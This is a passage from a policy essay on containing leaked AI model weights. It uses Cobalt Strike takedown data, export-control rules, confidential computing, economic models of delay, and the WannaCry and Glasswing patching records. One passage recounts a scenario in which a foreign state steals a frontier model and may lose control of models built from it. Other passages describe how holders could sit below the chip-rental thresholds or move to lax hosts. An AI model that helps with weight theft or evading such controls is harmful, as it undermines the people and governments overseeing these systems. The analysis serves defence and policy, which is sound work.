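Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, so it has a reason to report success, and it didn't explain in its announcement how it counted copies. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, provides a useful check. Its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) is the latest half-yearly count of newly observed servers that criminals use to control infected computers. The table includes Sliver, a free, open-source tool that does a similar job to Cobalt Strike.

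| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 6,428 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 4,013 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 4,232 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

Spamhaus counted only 34% fewer Cobalt Strike servers in late 2024 than it had a year earlier, and its next report showed a 10% rise in the very half-year when Fortra announced the 80% fall. The series begins after the court order, so it misses any early drop. The two organisations also seem to have counted different things. Spamhaus counts servers as they appear, while Fortra's figure may describe the copies in use at a given time, which also depends on how long they last:

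copies in use = new servers per week × average lifetime in weeks

If the number of new servers fell by a third and their average lifetime fell by 70%, the number in use would fall by 80%. Fast takedowns shorten lifetimes. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike servers were much shorter-lived than those of Viper, another attack tool. But Fortra didn't publish the average lifetime in 2023, so outsiders can't check whether shorter lifetimes explain the gap.

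Counts from after March 2025 are mixed. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections in 2025. The tool still accounted for more than half of the attack-tool servers the company found. That share was down from about two thirds, partly because the company had started to track more tools. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's persistence partly to how long its leaked source code has been available. Short-term counts can also mislead. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, brief jump in December 2025 that came from address blocks a newly established organisation had recently acquired.

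In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus recorded a 68% fall in Cobalt Strike servers, the largest since it began tracking the tool. It did not determine whether takedowns or criminals' own choices caused the fall. Cobalt Strike servers were by then 80% less common than in late 2023, but Cobalt Strike and Sliver servers combined were only 36% less common. The number of new control servers across all types of malware had fallen only from 15,226 to 14,952.

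Sliver became less common during 2024, when the campaign was at its height, and its count then grew sixfold in a year and a half. If criminals were replacing Cobalt Strike with Sliver, the campaign may have given defenders a year or more before the replacement was well under way. That delay would be worthwhile, but a much smaller gain than an 80% fall suggests.

### What would carry over to leaked models

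Responders would probably find a smaller share of the servers running leaked models than of Cobalt Strike servers, because a model can run on a server that isn't reachable from the internet. They could take down every server within a week of finding it and still miss most of the use.

A takedown also leaves the holder with the file, which takes only hours to copy to a new server. If each server lasts L days before a takedown and the holder needs R days to replace it, the holder is running the model for this share of the time:

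L / (L + R)

If a leaked copy runs for a week before each takedown and its holder needs a day to start again, it is running 88% of the time. Cutting the time before a takedown to one day reduces this to 50%. Leaving takedowns at a week but making the holder wait two weeks for a new account reduces it to 33%. Identity checks that slow a holder's return can matter more than fast takedowns, provided most companies with suitable machines apply them, because the holder can go to a company that doesn't.

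Some hosts ignore complaints. Spamhaus found 931 new criminal control servers in the first half of 2026 at Stark Industries, which it calls a "bulletproof" host, one that shelters criminal customers. Only DigitalOcean, a mainstream American company, had more, with 1,017. Cobalt Strike runs on cheap, ordinary servers, but a terabyte model needs large AI machines, and bulletproof hosts probably have few of them. Responders may therefore have an advantage against full-sized models run at scale that they lacked against Cobalt Strike. They lose that advantage once a compressed or distilled version is good enough, or when an open model can do the job, as Sliver did for criminals in place of Cobalt Strike.

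### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer can prepare for a leak by making its weights useless on other people's machines. With confidential computing, it stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key on a separate server. Before running the model, a chip sends the key server a signed statement identifying itself and its software. The server checks the statement before releasing the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside its sealed area. A thief who copies the file from a disk gets only encrypted data, and the developer can stop releasing keys to a machine it no longer trusts.

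Major cloud companies already offer the necessary hardware. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it into everyday use for inference. They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Managing keys for many machines is complicated, and different makers' chips lack a common standard for attestation. A common standard matters because, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, companies run their models on a mix of rented chips in shared data centres.

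Most current work on confidential computing covers inference rather than the snapshots saved during training. An employee who can read an unencrypted snapshot, or obtain the key, can still leak a file that runs anywhere. The sealed area also relies on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights to a skilled attacker.

Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant case. It would have no general-purpose software and no command for reading the weights out. Banks already protect encryption keys in devices that work this way, but those devices do simple calculations, while a weight module would need the power of a full AI chip. The researchers think it is probably several years from production. They cite leading firms' estimates that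 developing a case that could resist a well-resourced state would alone take 18 months to four years.

Another approach is to build the restriction into the model itself, so that even unencrypted weights would work only on particular chips. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave this idea their lowest readiness rating, meaning it had no working prototype.

Even a perfect module has to release the model's answers, so it can't rule out distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest revealing less in each answer and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider the problem unsolved for many uses.

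## Acting across borders

A court has power only over people and companies within its jurisdiction, but a terabyte of weights can cross a border in a few hours. Responders' options for dealing with a copy abroad depend mostly on the government there, which may be willing to help, be indifferent, or hold the weights itself.

### What each kind of government makes possible

If a foreign government cooperates, responders can get much the same help as at home. Local police can seize a drive, question its owner and order a host to keep its records. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, staff a contact point around the clock and can ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. Obtaining the data usually takes much longer, partly because many countries help only if the act is also a crime under their own law. Those laws often cover stealing a trade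 secret but may not cover running a file that somebody else stole. Even in the well-organised campaign against Cobalt Strike, takedowns took just under two weeks on average worldwide, compared with under one week in the United States. Responders have time for this process when the weights are spreading within a closed circle and copies double every 60 days, but not when the weights are available for public download.

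Asking foreign police to seize a copy of the weights is risky because the police will then have the weights. A country's justice ministry may want to help while its intelligence service wants the weights for itself. Responders can ask for a joint search, or for the police to destroy the drive in front of a witness, but neither rules out a copy made beforehand.

An indifferent government has too few investigators, has no relevant law, or does not want to lose a profitable industry. Its police do not answer requests, so responders have to put pressure on companies instead. The United States can add a data-centre operator to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Under a 2015 executive order, the Treasury can also freeze the assets of foreigners who steal trade secrets by hacking. These measures can ruin a company that buys Nvidia chips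 and banks in dollars, but they hardly affect a person who keeps the weights on a drive in a private building. Stopping that person requires the local police, and persuading them to act is probably the best use of diplomatic pressure on an indifferent government.

If a foreign government holds the weights, its police won't help recover them. Sanctions might deter another theft, but they won't remove the copy. Export controls on chips can limit how many copies the state runs at once, although running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Diplomats may do best to ask only that the state guard its copy and not share it. The state has almost no reason to give the weights back, but keeping them from others would protect its own advantage.

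### Treating weights as exports

The United States has tried to control weights as it controls sensitive goods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs many American export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a licence category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies would need permission to export such weights to a broad set of countries, to send them between foreign countries, or to transfer them within one. The category also covered some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

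The rule had large exceptions. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could move weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also did not cover open models, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed ECCN 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) and the extension to models trained abroad (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). In December 2026, American export law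 therefore has no category for the weights of advanced AI models as such. Stealing them is still a crime, and sending them abroad could still break other rules, for instance if the model was built for weapons work.

Restoring the category would do little about a copy that had already leaked. It would make leaks less likely, because a developer that wanted to store its weights in a foreign data centre would have to apply for a licence, and BIS could refuse or insist on better security. The 2025 rule also covered transfers between and within foreign countries, but a thief wouldn't apply for a licence, and the United States could punish only people it could identify and reach. Someone who received the file third-hand might have no American assets and no plans to travel there.

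The category might still have been useful against people peripherally involved in a leak. A foreign cloud company with American customers would have had another reason to refuse weights of doubtful origin. Prosecutors would not have had to prove theft to charge an employee who carried weights abroad.

Even this control might have ended after breakout. BIS exempted models whose weights were widely available, and its announcement did not distinguish between weights a developer had released and weights that had leaked. If a leaked model counted as widely available, the control on it would have ended just as it became easiest to get. Every closed model weaker than the leaked one might then have become exempt too.

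### Renting chips in another country

Chips are easier to control than files because they are much harder to copy. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS repeated this in May 2026. But Chinese companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

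The rule requires those who sell and operate the chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company, in Macau, China or 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a data centre would cross the threshold with 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 223 of its newer B300s.

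Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the prohibited use. BIS adds together the computing power of linked sites, so splitting the work among them doesn't avoid the rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs permission to start using chips already abroad for such customers. Operators that already provide these customers with significant computing power have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so some of this business may continue.

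The threshold leaves room to run leaked weights. A model like Kimi K3 needs at least eight chips of the B300 generation, so a Chinese company could run 27 copies abroad and stay below 12 million units. That is enough for a hacking group or a laboratory that wants to study a rival's model, but not for a company that wants to sell the model to millions of people. The rule also doesn't cover holders from countries that aren't on the list, or chips inside the United States.

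It could help in less direct ways. Holland & Knight note that BIS wants sellers to consider customers from other countries who train models for Chinese companies or supply them with models. A firm in Singapore that ran leaked weights for Chinese clients might therefore count towards the threshold. If monitors later traced an attack to a foreign data centre, police might learn from the ownership records who was renting the machines. BIS could go further and require a licence for any data centre that knowingly runs leaked weights, whoever the customer is.

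A court might stop the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS has now restricted remote access anyway.

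Restricting rentals could also make leaked copies harder to find. Barnett recommends that governments promote cloud access over direct sales to small buyers, because this keeps chips in a few large data centres where governments can track them. A company that can no longer rent may turn to smuggled chips, and outsiders would have little chance of learning which models it runs.

The rule is likely to hurt developers more than holders of leaked weights. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely. That estimate is for building new models and does not cover how long the rule would delay someone who already had leaked weights and needed only a few servers.

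Slower releases would also delay the arrival of substitutes for a leaked model, but a company that can't train a competitive model has more to gain from stealing one.

### When a foreign state steals the weights

*AI Emergency Preparedness* describes how such a theft might happen. An American developer has a model that can make long-term plans and run experiments at superhuman speed, and early estimates suggest it makes AI research ten times as fast. The developer stops work for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. American intelligence agencies have seen signs that foreign states know about the model. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The state then either loses control of them or keeps control and attacks other countries.

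In this scenario the developer's caution gives the thief a head start. The study identifies few options after the theft and suggests that governments might have to coordinate with every actor that has the weights. That could be too pessimistic if one state has a single well-guarded copy, since the two governments could at least negotiate to keep it from spreading further. But the study is probably right that most of the effort should come before the theft. It suggests that the government could lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker, disrupt the attacker's hacking operations in advance, or move the most dangerous research to a national laboratory with military-grade security.

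The study recommends ten steps to the US government. To learn of danger sooner, officials would interview developers' staff regularly, run a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, station inspectors inside the companies and train more of their own people. To respond faster, they would set up an emergency unit, write plans with defined triggers, hold drills and settle which agency does what. They would also make sure developers protect their weights. The tenth step, the only one that deals directly with copies in foreign hands, is to agree with other countries on forbidden uses and on channels for urgent messages.

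The study relied on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report who possessed their weights and how they protected them. President Trump has since revoked that order, and the reporting laws in California and New York only partly replace it. Cooperation between friendly governments looks better. British and American government testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 about a week after its announcement, so they can evidently exchange technical findings quickly. Planning for theft still seems to lag, as Gekker and colleagues found.

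### Deletion that nobody can prove

If the foreign state offered to delete its copy, other governments couldn't check that it had, and Barnett argues that better record-keeping wouldn't solve this. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole training process, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, by working out what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power use. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider because it has the machines.

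He concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, meaning models that could cause a catastrophe themselves or that someone could use or modify to produce a model that could. Once such a model exists, governments have to assume that copies survive, so they must monitor every cluster that could run it. The few places that can train a frontier model are much easier to find and watch than all the places that can run one.

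Barnett sees some precedent for intrusive checks between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles, which can't be copied the way model weights can. He also suggests using satellite images, studies of power supplies, and purchase records, which could reveal a hidden data centre but wouldn't detect a copy of the weights stored on a drive.

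All this is persuasive if the aim is to be sure that nobody has the model. Responders to a closed-circle leak can settle for less, because a deletion slows the spread even if nobody can prove it. Take the earlier example of five holders who together let a copy out once every 100 days on average, and assume that each is equally likely to do so. Suppose police in cooperative countries persuade three of them to delete their copies, and there is a 70% chance that each one really did. The chance that all three did is only 34%, but the average wait for the next escape still rises from 100 days to about 186, compared with 250 if all three deletions were certain.

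The calculation is too favourable if the holders who lie about deleting their copies are also the most likely to pass them on, which seems plausible. It also counts only the danger that a copy spreads. Barnett's argument still holds for a state, which gets everything it wanted from the theft by secretly keeping one copy, and for a model with which any single user could cause a catastrophe. The argument also matters politically in milder cases, because a government that suspects a rival has kept the weights may refuse to restrict its own companies. For most closed-circle leaks among criminals or companies, though, unproven deletions are well worth having. Officials who learn of a leak today can no longer prevent it, but they can take Barnett's advice about the next model.

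### How a neighbour can profit from restrictions

In a leak, the neighbours of a known holder are the organisations or jurisdictions that a copy could plausibly reach next, whether or not they share a border with it. If one country stops its data centres from running leaked weights and a neighbour doesn't, the neighbour can attract the business and become a haven.

Something similar happened with rented chips. As the United States tightened controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above their usual economic rank. National Law Review attributes this to data centres that sold computing power to Chinese companies, and probably also to some smuggling. The rentals appeared lawful under BIS's enforcement at the time, although BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of them. The host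 countries only had to allow a profitable business, which didn't require hostility to the United States.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Customers want to buy 100 units of computing a year to run a leaked model, and each unit earns its host a profit of $1 million. Some customers are criminals, and the damage they do with the model averages $3 million per unit in country A, which has more companies worth attacking, and $0.5 million per unit in country B. If both countries allow the business, each hosts 50 units. If A bans it, customers for 20 units give up and the other 80 units move to B. The table shows each country's profit minus its damage, in millions of dollars a year.

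| Policy | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Both allow it | −250 | 0 |
| A bans it, B allows it | −240 | +40 |
| Both ban it | 0 | 0 |

A's ban on its own barely helps A, which avoids $60 million of damage but gives up $50 million of profit. It helps B much more. B gained nothing from the leak while both countries allowed the business, but it now earns $40 million a year because the ban has sent it customers from A. If B joined the ban, A would be $240 million better off and B $40 million worse off.

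A could therefore pay B to close the business, and any sum between $40 million and $240 million a year would leave both better off. The Nunn–Lugar programme is a precedent of sorts. Under it, the United States paid from the early 1990s to secure and dismantle weapons in former Soviet states. But paying B to hand over the weights would be unwise, because B could keep a copy. A should pay in instalments for something it can observe, such as B's data centres closing the accounts.

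Payments work badly when there are other possible havens. Suppose that if B closed, 70 of the 80 units would move to a third country, C. The damage in A would then fall by only $30 million, so A would pay no more than that. B would want at least $75 million, because it would give up its $40 million gain and still suffer $35 million of damage from the copies running in C. A would have to reach a deal with B and C together, and other countries might start hosting leaked models so that they would be paid to stop.

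A can change B's decision without paying it, by sharing intelligence. B may not know that its data centres are running a leaked model. If so, its police may need only a fingerprint of the weights and a list of suspect machines. B may also underestimate the damage at home. It profits as long as each unit does less than $1 million of damage within B. If A can show that the true figure is $1.2 million, B is losing $16 million a year by hosting and should want to stop. But A would have to reveal some of what its agencies know, and B would have reason to suspect that A was exaggerating.

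To deter B, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the profit. If A has a 25% chance each year of detecting the business, it must threaten B with a penalty of more than $160 million to outweigh a $40 million gain. If intelligence from other countries raises the chance to 80%, a penalty of just over $50 million is enough. A threat also has an advantage over a payment when there are many possible havens, because A can make the same threat to all of them and pays nothing if they comply. However, A must be willing to bear the trade and diplomatic losses if one of them doesn't.

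The United States has made a threat of this kind over chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond by restricting imports or adding organisations to the Entity List. The rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Shortly before BIS released it, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These records would help investigators find machines large enough to run a leaked model, though they wouldn't identify the model itself.

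## Who is delayed and how the time is used

Takedowns, server closures and export rules slow only the people who don't yet have the weights. The first holder loses no time, although a shortage of chips may limit what they can do with their copy. The next recipients could be criminals, a rival state, hobbyists or a hospital's security staff, and the same measure can delay one by years and another by a few weeks. How much a delay helps also depends on what defenders do in that time.

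### Commey's model of withholding

The earlier estimates of useful delay come from Commey's model of a laboratory deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights. It compares sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, with defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. While the laboratory withholds the weights, both groups look for a substitute, and each has a constant chance of finding one in any month. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of s a year and defenders at a rate of d a year, their average waits are 1/s and 1/d years, and their chances of still having no substitute after t years are e^(−st) and e^(−dt), respectively.

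The baseline rates are s = 0.95 per year for adversaries and d = 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits for a substitute of about 12.6 and 17.1 months. After one year of withholding, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the weights would have given both groups the capability for certain, so at the one-year mark it would have added 39% of its full capability gain to adversaries and 50% to defenders.

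Commey also compares how long each group has the capability, using a discount rate ρ to give later years less weight. Under withholding, adversaries get a share s/(s + ρ) of the discounted access time they would have had with immediate publication, and defenders get d/(d + ρ). With Commey's ρ of 0.35, the shares are 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. A higher s or d raises that group's share, so withholding gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when s is greater than d. In that case, withholding delays both groups but delays defenders more.

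That result doesn't settle whether to restrict. An attacker may get more out of a capability than a defender does. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them. After a year, publication still adds more for adversaries (0.68 units) than for defenders (0.61). The comparison also leaves out opportunists, who would misuse a free download but wouldn't look for a substitute. Their rate of finding one is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the whole gain. And nobody can recall published weights if the decision turns out badly.

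Commey chose the rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, keeping the model under the laboratory's control was the best option in 18%. That share fell to 8% with narrower ranges and rose to 32% with wider ones, so the result depends heavily on the choice of ranges. The two rates may also be close in practice. If the easiest substitute is an open model, as GLM-5.3 is for hacking, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day and differ only in how quickly they put it to use.

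### What changes when the weights leak

Commey counts theft and leakage among the routes to a substitute. A leak opens that route, and responders have to decide how far to close it. In an example with invented numbers, a skilled criminal group would get a leaked copy after an average of three months, or another substitute at the adversaries' baseline rate. A casual misuser would get a leaked copy after an average of one year, or another substitute after an average of five years. A law-abiding company won't use stolen weights, so it waits for a substitute at the defenders' baseline rate. The table shows each actor's average wait for whichever comes first.

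| Actor | No restriction | 90% of leaked copies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First holder | None | None |
| Skilled criminal group | 2.4 months | 8.9 months |
| Casual misuser | 10 months | 40 months |
| Law-abiding defender | 17.1 months | 17.1 months |

The restriction delays the casual misuser most. It may delay the skilled group even less than the table suggests, because a persistent group can keep trying until something works. If the restriction stops only 35% of the copies that would have reached the group, the group waits 3.4 months on average.

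Withholding delays defenders more than adversaries at Commey's baseline rates, but containment in this example delays only the people who would use a stolen file. That advantage lasts only if responders don't restrict lawful access to models. If they also made open models harder to get, and the defenders' rate fell from 0.70 to 0.50 a year, defenders would wait 24 months on average instead of 17. Some defenders need a model they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its July break-in.

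The developer still has the model after a leak, so it can offer defenders supervised access on the day it discovers the theft. This shortens their wait without publishing anything, and looks especially sensible when a state has stolen the weights. Commey concludes that if the state already has an adequate substitute, keeping the model from defenders puts them at a disadvantage without weakening the state. Withholding it can then be justified only if doing so prevents enough misuse by other people, or enough irreversible harm.

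### The chance that defenders finish first

A model protects nobody until defenders have used it to find weaknesses, repaired them and installed the repairs. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders with early access finish this work in time:

chance = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

Here m is the rate at which defenders finish, so they need 1/m years on average. As before, s is the rate at which adversaries get an adequate substitute. T is the length of the head start in years, after which the laboratory publishes the model. The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes within T years.

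If defenders need six months on average (m = 2), adversaries work at a rate of s = 0.95, and the head start is six months (T = 0.5), defenders have about a 52% chance of finishing first. An unlimited head start would raise that 52% only to 68%. Doubling the defenders' speed instead would raise it to 74%, while halving the adversaries' rate would raise it only to 57%, because a slower adversary doesn't help defenders who run out of time. A long head start helps very little if defenders are slow and adversaries are quick. In Commey's example, with m = 0.5, s = 4 and a head start of a full year, defenders have an 11% chance of finishing first.

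A leak has no scheduled publication date, but a breakout has the same effect as publication and can come at any time. If breakouts happen at a rate of b a year, the chance that defenders finish before adversaries do and before a breakout is m/(m + s + b). The closed circle of five holders described earlier lets a copy out once every 100 days on average, so b is 3.65 if every escape is a public upload. With m and s as before, defenders have a 30% chance of finishing first. If responders prevent 90% of the escapes, the chance rises to 60%, and if defenders also work twice as fast, it rises to 75%.

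The formula treats defence as a single job. When thousands of organisations must each protect themselves, it makes more sense to read the result as the average share that finish in time.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

In 2017 defenders wasted much of a similar head start against EternalBlue, a stolen hacking tool that used a flaw in Windows file sharing to break into computers. According to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used the tool for more than five years, and some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

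Symantec's *Buckeye* recounts that in August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release samples of stolen tools and offered the full set to the highest bidder. The leak therefore began with something like a closed group of holders who were willing to sell. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the NSA told Microsoft about the theft but not the public. Russo infers a warning of this kind from the timing of Microsoft's response. Microsoft cancelled its regular round of updates in February 2017 and fixed the flaw in March, when the Shadow Brokers had shown only a list of file names.

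Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) dates the patch to 14 March. According to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018), the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and criminals used it on 12 May to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. Defenders had 31 days to install the patch before EternalBlue was published and 59 days before the attack.

WannaCry still hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the attack's effects on England's National Health Service (NHS), shows why many hospitals had not installed the patch. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told them to install it on 17 March and again on 28 April. But it could not force them to, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows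 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. It would probably have done more damage if a researcher had not triggered a kill switch on the evening of the attack.

If people install a patch at a constant rate and take six months on average, only 28% of machines have it after 59 days, compared with 86% if they take one month on average. The NHS could move quickly once it was under attack. Two days after the outbreak, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches, although some had probably done so before the attack. Managing internet firewalls would also have protected hospitals, even those that had not installed the patch.

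A public warning that thieves had a working exploit might have persuaded hospitals to act sooner. It might also have helped other attackers find the flaw, but Russo argues that Microsoft's patch had in effect already disclosed it.

Symantec found that Buckeye, an espionage group, had been using a variant of one of the other leaked tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published that tool. Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the tool, but thinks the group may have rebuilt it from captured network traffic. So although the time before publication may have delayed the criminals behind WannaCry, it did not delay Buckeye's use of this tool.

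Many machines remained exposed for years. *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) cited an estimate that up to 1.7 million internet-connected devices were still vulnerable. In March 2020, *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* (Dark Reading, 2020) reported that more than 100 sources were attacking with EternalBlue every day. *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) reported only 5,565 vulnerable internet-facing machines in July 2022. The 2019 and 2022 figures may come from different tests, so the real fall could be smaller than they suggest.

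### Using the time to adapt

On one view, delay is meant to give people time to adapt, so responders should judge a restriction by the protection people build while it lasts. Restriction alone can't hold a capability back for long, because substitutes keep getting cheaper to build. But once a hospital has repaired a flaw, it is safe from attacks through that flaw, whoever has the model. Adaptation mostly means patching software when the leaked model helps hackers. If the model helps people make pathogens, it could mean that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

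In 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything as good. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of those flaws had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

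By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. It warns that releasing a patch doesn't mean many users have installed it. The public could already download GLM-5.3, a roughly comparable model, by that date, so much of the head start was gone while most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

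VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate tally from the 629. Only 15 of the 217 had appeared since September. VulnCheck has its own security products to sell, and Anthropic has reasons to present its project well, but by either count far more vulnerabilities have been found than fixed.

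The human work is the slow part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic lacks the people to check everything its models find. If the checks are skipped, maintainers have to do them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

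A finished patch still has to reach users. The security company Tuskira estimates that getting from a private report to a fix running in a company's systems takes three to five months (Help Net Security, *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, 2026). Testing an ordinary update commonly takes two to six weeks of that. Companies could test less, but *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which suggest that rushed patches are breaking things.

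These figures imply very different values of m. If a fix takes four months on average, m is 3, and defenders with a six-month head start have a 65% chance of finishing first when s is 0.95. If maintainers had had the 5,087 reports for three months on average, which is a guess, a repair rate of 12% would put m at about 0.5 and the chance at 18%. The 65% figure applies only to flaws that somebody fixes, and the 18% figure leaves out the time users take to install the fix.

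Organisations that repair their own code are better at fixing flaws than volunteer maintainers. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they could change their own code without going through anyone else. After a leak, a developer would probably get the most protection per week by first giving access to companies that write widely used software and can push updates to their users. It could fund volunteer maintainers at the same time, since more bug reports hardly help people who can't keep up with the ones they have.

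Defenders don't need to fix every flaw equally fast. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. But defenders have to guess which flaws attackers will exploit, and attackers with a leaked model might be able to exploit many more. Among the flaws that attackers did exploit, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

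Defenders may also lose part of the head start they get from secrecy. Maintainers usually keep a flaw quiet until a patch is ready, but InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy is less effective now that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If he is right, defenders' own repairs help attackers to some extent, and maintainers need to release fixes soon after starting work on them.

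### Harms with no timely defence

The objection to relying on adaptation is that nobody can build a defence against some harms in time. The WannaCry attack was a small example, when about 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and hospitals could not update these themselves. They could disconnect the scanners from the network, but staff then had trouble sending scan results to other parts of the hospital. Microsoft issued a patch for XP immediately after the attack.

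A new pathogen would be far more serious. Regulators first approved a Covid-19 vaccine on the basis of large trials about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Screening DNA orders might stop some people from making a known pathogen, but it does nothing once the pathogen is spreading. A state with its own equipment may not need to order DNA.

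If no defence is possible, m is zero, and the chance of finishing first is also zero, however long the head start. Delay can still help by shortening the period of danger. Suppose that a dangerous model, once widely available, brings a 2% risk of catastrophe each year until a defence arrives in ten years. The total risk is about 18.1%. Containment that delays wide availability by six months reduces this to 17.3%. That reduction may be well worth having if the catastrophe would kill millions of people, but getting the defence five years sooner would reduce the risk to 9.5%. If no defence ever arrives, the delay only postpones the danger.

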